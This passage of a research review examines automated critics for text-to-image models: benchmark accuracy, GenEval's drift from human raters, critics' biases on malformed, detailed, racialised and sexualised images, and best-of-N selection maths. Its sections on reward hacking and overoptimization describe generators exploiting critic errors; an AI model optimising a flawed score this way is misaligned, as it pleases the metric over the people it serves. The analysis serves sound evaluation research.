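HPSv2.1, a small preference model, was the best critic for prompt match, but it scored the unsafe image above the safe one more often than the reverse. So did ImageReward, even though its annotators rated harmlessness among other criteria. Covering part of an image may make it look less natural or match its prompt less well, and preference models penalise both.

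GPT-4o's accuracy on the safety pairs depends heavily on how ties are counted. It never scored the unsafe image higher, but it seems to have given the two images equal scores on about two thirds of the pairs. If ties count as errors, its accuracy falls from 100% to 35.3%. It would be a reliable critic only for pairs where its scores differ.

A related weakness of the bias test is that a critic could get 100% by giving every image the same score. Chen and colleagues asked critics how likely the person in an image was to have a given occupation, and counted a pair of images as correct if people of different ages, races or genders got nearly the same score. The small open model LLaVA-1.5-7b did best, with 83.7%, but it was also one of the worst at telling which image matched the prompt.

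Some judges' choices in this test depended heavily on the order of the images. InternVL-Chat 1.5 picked the better match 75.8% of the time when that image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Its average of 55.3% is not much better than chance, and a test that used only one order could have made it look much better or much worse than that.

The published version of *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds composition and visualisation to the categories and keeps the main conclusion that small scoring models beat open vision-language judges on prompt match and image quality, while the judges do better on safety and bias. The scoring models' advantage no longer holds against the best open judges, at least for overall preference. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the open judge Qwen3-VL-32B is about four points more accurate than the scoring model HPSv3.

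Even for prompt faithfulness alone, different critics agree best with people on different tasks. Kasaei and colleagues compared 12 critics with human ratings of images in eight categories. The table gives Spearman correlations for the best critic in each category and for two widely used critics. DA Score, which has the highest correlation for colour, checks whether each object has the attributes that the prompt gives it.

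| Category | Best critic | Its correlation | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.772 | 0.580 | 0.282 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.535 |
| Left, right, above, below | VQAScore | 0.533 | 0.394 | 0.369 |
| In front, behind | DSG | 0.427 | 0.401 | 0.315 |
| Actions and other relations | HPS | 0.535 | 0.512 | 0.439 |
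| Counting | TIFA | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.223 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.638 | 0.424 | 0.276 |

The 2,400 images cover eight categories, with about 300 in each, so small differences may be due to chance, such as DSG's lead of 0.011 for objects in front of or behind others. But the differences for colour and complex prompts are large, and CLIPScore is not the best in any category. The LAION aesthetic predictor stays below 0.2 in every category, as expected, since it doesn't use the prompt.

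These images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods built on them, all of which made obvious mistakes. ImageReward can therefore do well here and still score 54.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the images are newer and the differences between them are subtler.

In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) show that the same critic's agreement with people can vary widely between datasets. Across seven datasets with human ratings, VQAScore's rank correlation with people ranged from 0.33 to 0.70, and ImageReward's from 0.13 to 0.62. The team's own critic, DynEval-4B, learned from a larger judge's answers and used no human ratings. It did best on five of the seven datasets, but its correlations also varied, from 0.49 to 0.80. All three critics had their lowest correlation on the same dataset, so some of the variation probably comes from how hard the images are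 or how consistent the raters were. A developer who reads that a critic has a correlation of 0.7 with human judgement can't assume it will be similar for other prompts and generators.

### How GenEval lost touch with human raters

A critic's agreement with people can also change over time, even if the critic stays the same. The best-documented case is GenEval, a 2023 test of prompt faithfulness that many developers use to report progress. It has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. An object detector finds the objects in each image, CLIP identifies their colours after the background is removed, and a formula calculates their relative positions from the boxes around them. The score is the share of images that pass.

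When GenEval came out, it agreed with human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of the images where the annotators were unanimous. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in December 2025 with eight generators released over several years. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. Six of the generators also produced a second set of images from prompts that a language model had made more detailed, which brought the total to 23,226 annotations. All three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images.

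The table shows results for the original prompts. The last column contains a calculation explained below.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap, in points | Gap if GenEval always misjudged 17% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 | −8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 | −9.2 |
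| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.1 | −7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 | −12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 | −14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 | −14.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Papers often present gains of 2 or 3 points as progress, so errors of this size matter. GenEval also ranked Gemini below both Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people rated it highest.

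GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's images and people rejected 6.9%, so people must have accepted at least 72% of the images that GenEval rejected. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for following complicated prompts, reports a similar result, although it used another critic, GPT-5.5, to check GenEval. GenEval rejected 227 of the method's images, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those (83.7%) to be correct.

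Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the age of GenEval's components. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and newer generators make images that look different from both those photographs and older generators' output. Some of GenEval's rules also reject correct images. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, for example, the boxes around the two objects overlap so much that the formula may not register the suitcase as under the table.

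Simple arithmetic may explain much of the growth, though, even if the detector has not become any less accurate. Suppose that GenEval misjudges a share e of images, whether they are correct or not. If people accept a share h of the images, then

GenEval score = (1 − e)h + e(1 − h) = h + e(1 − 2h)

When about half the images are correct, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected images nearly cancel out, so the score looks accurate. When almost all are correct, few can be wrongly accepted, so nearly every error lowers the score. The last column of the table shows the formula's results with e at 17%, the error rate when GenEval came out. The formula predicts a gap of 14.7 points for Gemini, and its average prediction for the four newest generators is close to the actual average gap.

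The formula doesn't explain everything. People gave FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium similar scores, but GenEval's gap was almost twice as large for FLUX. The same is true to a lesser extent of Gemini and Qwen-Image. So the look of a generator's images also seems to matter, as Kamath and colleagues argue. Still, a critic with a fixed error rate can pass an early check and later become misleading simply because generators improve, so a growing gap doesn't by itself prove that the critic has got worse at judging new images.

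In either case, GenEval can no longer measure progress. If e is 17%, a perfect generator would score 83%, and developers would see room for improvement that didn't exist. On the expanded prompts, people already accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from the four newest generators.

### Do newer methods drift less?

GenEval 2, the replacement from the same team, has longer prompts with up to ten parts. In human evaluation, the best generator got every part right for only 35.8% of prompts, so generators still have plenty of room to improve. The test's scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a separate question about each part of the prompt.

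To test Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues collected human labels for half of the benchmark and measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a fully correct image scores higher than one with a mistake. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the geometric-mean version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. VQAScore scored 91.2% with GPT-4o instead.

These figures are high partly because the compared images can come from different prompts. Generators make few mistakes with three-part prompts and nearly always fail with ten-part ones, so a critic can do well by giving low scores to images from difficult prompts. Each image had one human annotator, although all three annotators in a pilot study agreed on 91% of 200 cases.

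The team then looked for benchmark drift with three judges of different ages: Qwen2-VL from August 2024, Qwen2.5-VL from January 2025 and Qwen3-VL from September 2025. For each judge, they calculated the AUROC of VQAScore and Soft-TIFA separately for each of the eight generators. VQAScore agreed well with people on images from generators older than the judge, and increasingly badly on images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less.

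The decline began at different points for the three judges, depending on when each came out. This suggests that the judges are less reliable on kinds of images that did not exist when they were trained. If the decline came from newer generators making subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to find, all three judges should have trouble with the same generators. The evidence is not conclusive, because it covers only three judges from one family and eight generators.

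Kamath and colleagues think Soft-TIFA may hold up better because a small question, such as whether the pigs are pink, is less sensitive to the overall look of an image than a question about the whole prompt. They also warn that it could drift in the same way over a longer period. Replacing the judge regularly would help, but scores from different years would then be comparable only if someone rescored the old images. The team prefers open models as judges because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, and then nobody could reproduce the earlier scores.

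### When developers tune for the test

A fixed set of prompts can become a poor test even if the critic's accuracy never changes, because developers can choose settings that happen to suit those prompts. Wang and colleagues simulated this with four sets of 500 prompts from the same source. They tried 26 settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without further training, and picked the one with the highest VQAScore on one set. On the other three sets, that setting ranked 22nd out of 26 on average and kept at most 14% of its original gain over the default settings. On one of those sets, it scored worse than the default.

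Their solution is to generate new prompts continuously, so that nobody can tune for them in advance. This deals with overfitting to the prompts, but it doesn't correct any consistent bias in the critic.

A critic's test score can be inflated if the test's preference pairs were in its training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found an example in VL-RewardBench, which tests judges of written answers about images. Of its 1,247 pairs, 326 overlapped with a public training set. Critics fine-tuned on that set scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on them, but had no lead on the rest. Multimodal RewardBench 2 is also public, so a high score from a critic trained since its release means little until someone has checked the training data for overlap.

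## What do critics systematically misjudge?

A critic's accuracy measures how often it errs, but not whether its errors consistently favour one kind of image. Suppose a critic's score is an image's true quality plus 0.1 points for each unit of colour saturation. Ordinary images for the same prompt differ by only a unit or two of saturation, so the bonus rarely changes which one scores higher, and the critic looks accurate. But a generator could raise saturation by 30 units, and the 3-point bonus would then outweigh a large loss of quality. Random errors don't accumulate this way, because no particular change to an image reliably produces them.

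The remedy depends on where the error comes from. If a critic's scores differ from its raters' judgements, perhaps because its backbone captures little detail in hands, more preference pairs about hands or a better backbone should help. But if the raters themselves favour attractive faces, more votes from the same people will only make the critic reproduce their bias more precisely. The developer then has to change the raters, the question they are asked or the images they judge.

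### Malformed objects

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of generated images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but one was clean and the other had a visible defect. They counted a tie as half a correct answer.

| Critic | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Malformed image scored higher | Accuracy |
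|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58.2% |
| ORM (judge of prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56.2% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% |

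A critic that guessed at random would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while the aesthetic predictor and MANIQA seem to favour the malformed images.

Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward mostly miss defects, often giving a clean image and a malformed one the same score. Grounding DINO did this on 71% of pairs, probably because it only checks whether the requested objects are present, and malformed objects still count. When UnifiedReward's scores differed, it was right on 78% of pairs. HPS always gave different scores but was wrong almost half the time. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the clean image 0.227 and the malformed one 0.290.

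HPSv2.1 did well on MJ-Bench's artefact pairs, so it can detect some kinds of damage. But the blurred and repainted areas in those pairs can disturb the picture's texture, while the defects in Hong and colleagues' pairs are structural errors in images that may otherwise look polished.

Raters would probably disagree with this, since few people want a malformed handbag. But the labels record only which image has a defect, and a hurried rater might still choose a vivid picture with a bent chair leg. A vision-language model can find many of these defects when prompted to look for them. With a prompt tuned for this, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 80% on the same pairs.

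Blur can raise a critic's score. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) blurred 210 photographs of real faces and scored them with the prompt "a photo". The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward gave the blurred versions lower scores, but PickScore scored strongly blurred faces higher than the originals.

### Bodies and other attributes

For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. They rated each pair on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition (whether things are placed as described in the prompt), presence of the requested objects, and style, then gave an overall rating. Vision-language judges rated the same pairs on the same scales.

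GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated at 0.46 with people's, slightly below PickScore's 0.50. Its correlations on single attributes ranged from 0.34 for style to 0.50 for requested objects. Each pair had only one human rater, so rater noise lowers all these figures.

People's overall ratings correlated closely with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated closely with object presence. Such a judge would tend to favor an image that includes every requested object, even if people preferred the other image.

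In one study, GPT-4o's ratings of separate attributes were almost unrelated, while people's often rose and fell together. The team takes this as a sign that models assess images differently from people. The difference may partly reflect a human bias, since someone who likes an image may rate it higher on every attribute. If so, a judge that copied the human pattern would be less useful for identifying what is wrong with an image.

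On the real pairs, GPT-4o did about as well on anatomy (0.40) as on aesthetics (0.38), but it had trouble with anatomy in a separate test. The team rendered a 3D human body, half the time with normal joint angles and half with impossible ones, and asked whether each body was anatomically correct.

| Judge | Anatomy | Left, right, above, below |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% |
| Best model fine-tuned for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% |
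| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8% | 57.4% |

The general judges were at chance on anatomy, largely because they mistook energetic but possible poses, such as running or kicking a ball, for impossible ones. A critic with this error would favour images of people standing still. When the models were asked to estimate the joint angles first, their estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%.

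The team blames the judges' image encoders, which learned from captions. Captions may describe a man kicking a ball, but they seldom describe his knee. Fine-tuning on labelled bodies helped only a little, so more examples may not be enough. These judges all date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the exact figures are out of date.

### Rich detail

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), argue that critics built on CLIP and BLIP underrate detailed images. They divide the information in an image v into what it shares with the prompt t and everything else:

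I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

They then treat CLIP's cosine as roughly the shared information divided by a term that grows with the total information in the image:

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

For example, suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image shares 3 of them and adds 1 of its own, so it scores 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. A richer image shares 3.6 units but adds 5.4 more, in things like background and texture, so it scores 3.6 / √(4 × 9) = 0.6. The richer image shows more of what the prompt asked for but scores lower. The formula is only an analogy, because CLIP's cosine doesn't literally measure information.

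To avoid the penalty, the team's ICT score (image-contained-text) stops rewarding closeness to the prompt beyond a threshold θ:

C(v, t) = min(CLIP(v, t) / θ, 1)

If θ is 0.3, an image with a cosine of 0.24 gets a target of 0.8, and images with cosines of 0.3 and 0.36 both get 1. Each training triplet contains a rejected and a preferred image from Pick-a-Pic and a third image that a recent generator made from a more detailed version of the prompt. The first two get targets from the formula, with the rejected image's target capped at the preferred one's. The third always gets a target of 1. A fine-tuned CLIP learns to predict these targets.

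The HP (high preference) score comes from a second network that takes only the image as input. It learns to rank the third image above the preferred one, and the preferred one above the rejected one. ICT-HP is the product of the two scores.

| Critic | Preferred image over rejected image | Detailed image over preferred image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
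| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% |

Only the first column of figures measures agreement with people. For the rest, the team assumed that the detailed image was always better, without asking people to vote. ICT-HP's perfect score may mean that it learned to recognise the recent generator's look. On pairs that people judged, it scored more than 8 points below PickScore. PickScore and HPSv2 also chose the detailed image on most pairs, so they don't consistently penalise detail.

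A fairer comparison uses one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with both the original and the detailed prompts. The detailed prompts lowered the average CLIP cosine from 0.340 to 0.326 and the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. PickScore's average fell by only 0.02 points, which implies that images from the detailed prompts would win 49.5% of votes. The penalty seems real for CLIP but negligible for PickScore. Some of the drop may be justified if the longer prompts led the generator away from the original request.

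The best human evidence is indirect. Ba and colleagues tuned the generator on different critics, and ten annotators compared the resulting images for 300 prompts. The annotators preferred images from the ICT-HP version to those from the PickScore version 71.4% of the time. This suggests that PickScore fails to reward something people like, although it doesn't isolate detail as the cause. To the extent that the error comes from the backbone's original training, more votes of the same kind may correct it only slowly, and a new training target is a sensible remedy.

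### Ugliness on request

Critics can also mark an image down for doing what the prompt asked. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* against applying one standard of beauty to every user, started with 300 everyday captions. They had a language model rewrite each caption to request features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or smudged shapes. They then compared images made from the two versions, scoring both against the rewritten caption.

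Critics tend to favour conventional, polished images, even when the prompt asks for something else. When one prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture, HPSv3 scored the picture that complied 0.17 and the conventional one 11.56. It scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI images score about 10 to 15. These are selected examples, but the same tendency appeared more broadly across preference models.

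The raters are probably not the only cause. People who request a grim, blurry picture presumably want one, but few training prompts ask for such pictures, so a critic can learn that attractive images win without learning the exceptions. Votes on such prompts, preferably from the people who wrote them, would supply examples of those exceptions. Guo and colleagues also point out that nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were aged 18 to 40, and that its 95% confidence filter discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes.

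### Whose taste is in the aesthetic predictor?

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) audited the LAION aesthetic predictor on art as well as web images. Researchers often keep only images that score at least 6.5 out of 10. Of 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 scored that high, including 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 72 oil paintings. None came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

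The museum figures don't separate the effect of culture from that of medium, since some departments hold mostly paintings and others mostly objects such as pots and statues. Medium is less of a problem in WikiArt, a collection of mainly Western art from the 1850s to the 1950s. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rewards realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits.

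Among 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had scored at least 4.5, those with captions mentioning women were more likely to reach 6.5, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. This affects which images a generator is trained on, but it doesn't prove that the predictor responds to gender, because captions that mention women may accompany different kinds of pictures, such as more studio portraits.

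Many of the predictor's preferences match its training data. About 60% of the images were photographs from an English-language photo contest site. Another 34% were generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were images with logos, rated by 18 volunteers. LAION's founder weighted the three sources according to his own taste.

Some of the error comes from combining ratings from contests with different themes. Voters judged how good a photograph was for its theme, and photographs on themes like fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor treats those votes as absolute ratings, so it may have learned to mark down grim subjects even if the voters thought the photographs were excellent.

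A critic can reproduce its own raters' taste and still disagree with other people. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives the predictor's rank correlation with human aesthetic ratings as only 0.29 on a newer test set, ERIA-1K. It also shows the predictor overrating anime and casual snapshots, which fits poorly with a simple preference for realism. The evidence for this overrating is a handful of example images, while Taylor and colleagues' art scores cover about 330,000 images.

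### Sexualised images and changed faces

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), tested what critics do to pictures of people when someone optimises an image for a higher score. Their method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise ε in 100 small steps:

ε_new = ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, p), p)]

G(ε, p) is the image for prompt p, R is the critic's score, K keeps the noise close to ordinary noise, η sets the step size, and λ sets the critic's weight. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises the bracketed total fastest, so the image changes in whatever way most raises the critic's score.

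The first prompts named a person's gender and often an ordinary activity, as in "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". A classifier then checked the images for sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin as a share of the visible person also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of the critics tested.

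To study race, the team searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular racial group from a prompt that named only an occupation, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They then optimised the image and classified the person's apparent race by comparing the image's CLIP features with those of portraits of people who had stated their own race. The table shows the share of images in each starting group that the classifier labelled White after optimisation. The last row shows results for a control reward, which is computed from fine pixel detail and involves no training data.

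| Reward | Started as Black | Started as Asian | Started as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 78.4% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 63.6% |
| Control | 10.4% | 15.0% | 90.3% |

Almost any change to the noise might turn some subjects White, because the generators tend to produce White people for many occupations. In the control, this happened to only 10.4% of the Black subjects, far fewer than with HPS or ImageReward. Minimising the HPS score instead of maximising it turned 23.6% White, so the direction of optimisation matters. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP more than 26%.

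Not every critic pushes towards White faces. PickScore had about the same effect as the control on Black subjects, and the aesthetic predictor moved more than a third of the White subjects into other groups. The experiment covers only three one-step generators, and the classifier measures resemblance rather than identity, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

The team also had critics score sets of images that differed mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones. When the prompt named an occupation, the critics tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs, according to US labour statistics. This tendency was weaker in majority-female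 jobs, as men scored higher in many of them.

### Did the raters want this?

PickScore's effect on images of women probably comes from the user choices it was trained on. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that Pick-a-Pic contains many sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts. Tuning a generator on PickScore produced more such images than tuning on HPSv2, even for harmless prompts. People who typed a sexual prompt may well have preferred the more revealing image, but that doesn't show what they would want when the prompt is for someone eating a pizza. Removing the unsafe prompts might help, as might adding harmless prompts on which raters reject the sexualised image.

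The origin of the racial preferences is less clear. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, found that the human choices in Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2's dataset already favoured images of White people, and that critics trained on those choices amplified the imbalance. However, White people could also be overrepresented among winning images because generators drew them more often or more skilfully, so the imbalance does not necessarily show that voters preferred White people.

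Xu's audit shows how easily an apparent skin-tone bias can mislead. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in each picture. On 54 generated images, the aesthetic predictor favoured darker skin so strongly that picking the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the result by about one step on a six-step skin-tone scale. On 210 real photographs, the shift disappeared. The predictor scored versions close to the original highest and gave lower scores to changes in either direction. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin had a similar effect, so the predictor was mainly penalising altered photographs rather than a skin tone.

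As Xu stresses, this doesn't refute Abdel Magid and colleagues, because lightness is only one part of how people perceive race. It does cast some doubt on their scoring tests, which also used synthetic images. The objection applies less to the noise experiment, because generated images are what developers optimise. To find out whether the preference for White faces comes from the critics or the raters, researchers could show the matched faces to people recruited the same way as the original raters. If those people chose evenly, better-balanced training pairs might remove the critics' preference. If they also favoured White faces, a more accurate critic would keep the bias, and developers would need to correct for it.

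## How far can a critic be trusted to pick the best of many samples?

In best-of-N selection, the user sees only the image that the critic scores highest. The gain depends mostly on how closely the critic's scores follow image quality when N is small, but on which images get the very highest scores when N is large. A critic that ranks nearly every pair of images correctly can still misjudge the top-scoring ones.

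### The gain when errors are random

The simplest model assumes that the quality Q and the critic's score S are jointly normal with correlation ρ across a generator's images for one prompt. Both then follow bell curves, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. With each expressed in standard deviations from its average,

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where ε is normal noise unrelated to the score. The critic picks the image with the largest S. On average, that largest value is m(N), the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The noise in the picked image still averages zero, so

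expected gain in quality = ρ × m(N)

For eight images, m is 1.42, so a perfect rater (ρ = 1) would on average pick an image 1.42 standard deviations better than a random one. A critic with ρ = 0.5 would gain half as much.

Developers usually know a critic's pairwise accuracy rather than ρ, but in this model one determines the other. For any two images, the difference in score and the difference in quality are also jointly normal with correlation ρ. After rescaling, they behave like the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the lines. The shadows point in opposite directions for a share arccos(ρ)/π of arrows. In the remaining cases the critic picks the better image:

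pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31, and 70% to about 0.59. The table shows the expected gains in standard deviations.

| Images per prompt | Critic with 60% accuracy | Critic with 70% accuracy | Perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 0.87 | 1.66 | 2.83 |

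The 60% critic needs about 180 images to match the 70% critic's gain from eight. When picking from eight images, the 60% critic would choose one that beats a fresh random image about 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the 70% critic and 89% for a perfect rater.

The accuracy in this formula has to be measured on pairs of images from the same generator, because those are the only pairs the critic compares when selecting a sample. Qwen3-VL-32B's 71.0% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2's pairs from different generators would imply a gain of 0.87 standard deviations from picking the best of eight images. Its 59.1% on pairs from the same generator implies a gain of only 0.40, so a developer who used the first figure would expect more than twice the benefit. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark filters its pairs heavily.

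The standard deviation in quality among samples can also be small. If a generator's images for a prompt all look much the same, even a perfect rater gains little by picking the best one.

### When the highest score is a mistake

In the normal model, quality always rises with N, although ever more slowly. The result changes if the critic overrates images with a rare flaw. Suppose 1% of images have a flaw that makes the critic rank them above all others, such as a texture it scores as fine detail. The chosen image is then flawed whenever any of the N images is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

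Suppose also that the critic is 70% accurate on clean images and that a flawed image is 3 standard deviations worse than the average clean one. The last column gives the expected quality of the critic's pick relative to the average clean image.

| Images per prompt | Chance that the pick is flawed | Expected quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.44 |
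| 64 | 47% | −0.70 |
| 256 | 92% | −2.64 |

The quality of the critic's pick peaks when it chooses from eight images. By 64, users would be better off with a random image, even though the critic's score is still rising. Making the critic more accurate on clean images would raise the peak, but it wouldn't change the chance of a flawed pick.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one flawed and one clean image, so getting every such pair wrong lowers the critic's accuracy from 70% to 68.6%. In a test with 1,000 pairs, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

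Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a similar case exactly. The paper is about language models, but the arithmetic applies to any generator. This one has only five possible outputs:

| Output | Share of samples | True quality | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
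| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The critic is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly overrates the two rare ones. If F_i is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than output i, the chance that best-of-n returns output i is

F_i^n − F_(i−1)^n

For output c and eight samples, this is 0.96⁸ − 0.8⁸, or 55%. Averaging over all five outputs gives the following results.

| Samples | Critic's average score | Average true quality |
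|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, the generator has usually produced the excellent output c but not yet d or e. With 64 samples, the critic picks d about 65% of the time. This critic would do well on a pairwise test, picking the better of two different outputs 94% of the time, because nearly all random pairs involve only a, b and c.

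Wahi also tries a critic that gives its highest score, 0.90, to the worst and most common output, a. Selecting with this critic lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.18 with two samples and to almost zero with eight. But its pairwise accuracy is only 21%, so a developer would notice the problem straight away. The dangerous errors for selection are those too rare to affect accuracy but common enough to turn up among N samples.

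### How real critics behave as N grows

Measuring the whole curve takes an enormous number of human judgements. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large critic in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers from a language model, and the team trained smaller critics on those labels. They then selected answers with a small critic and scored the selected answers with the large one. Their curves therefore show how far a small critic can be trusted to match the large critic, rather than human raters.

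They describe the strength of selection by how far it moves the outputs away from what the model would normally produce. For best-of-n, this distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It is about 1.2 for 8 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 10 for 60,000. With d as its square root, the gain in true score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial benefit per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly the critic's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The team found this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger critics and critics with more training data produced higher peak gains, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

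This decline is much gentler than in the example with a 1% flaw. If the gain peaked at 64 samples, the formula would give 85% of the peak gain at 8 samples, 87% at 1,000 and still 40% at 60,000. Choosing an N somewhat above the best value would then lose little of the gain. A critic with one severe blind spot could perform much worse than this average pattern.

Gao and colleagues also prove that if a critic's score is true quality plus independent normal noise, true quality can only rise with the score. The declines they observed must therefore come from some other kind of error.

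The number of samples at which quality peaks depends on the critic. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 25% of the critic's training labels were wrong and selection made answers worse beyond 16 samples. In the paper's own tests, with a critic that had little training data, the decline began after 32. These results show that the decline can begin at sample sizes developers actually use, but they are for text, so they don't give a safe N for images.

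### What people thought of the selected images

The most useful human data for image selection comes from *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024). They generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three people labelled each of the 27,500 images as a good or bad match for its prompt. All the comparisons are between images from one generator for one prompt, as in best-of-N selection.

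How much a critic can improve results by selection depends on how many of the samples are good. For ten prompts about colours, 91.2% of images were labelled good, so a critic could add little. For ten prompts that asked for written text, only two of 500 images (0.4%) were good, so even a perfect rater choosing from eight images would nearly always see only bad ones. Selection can help most between these extremes, where good images are fairly common but a user can't count on getting one.

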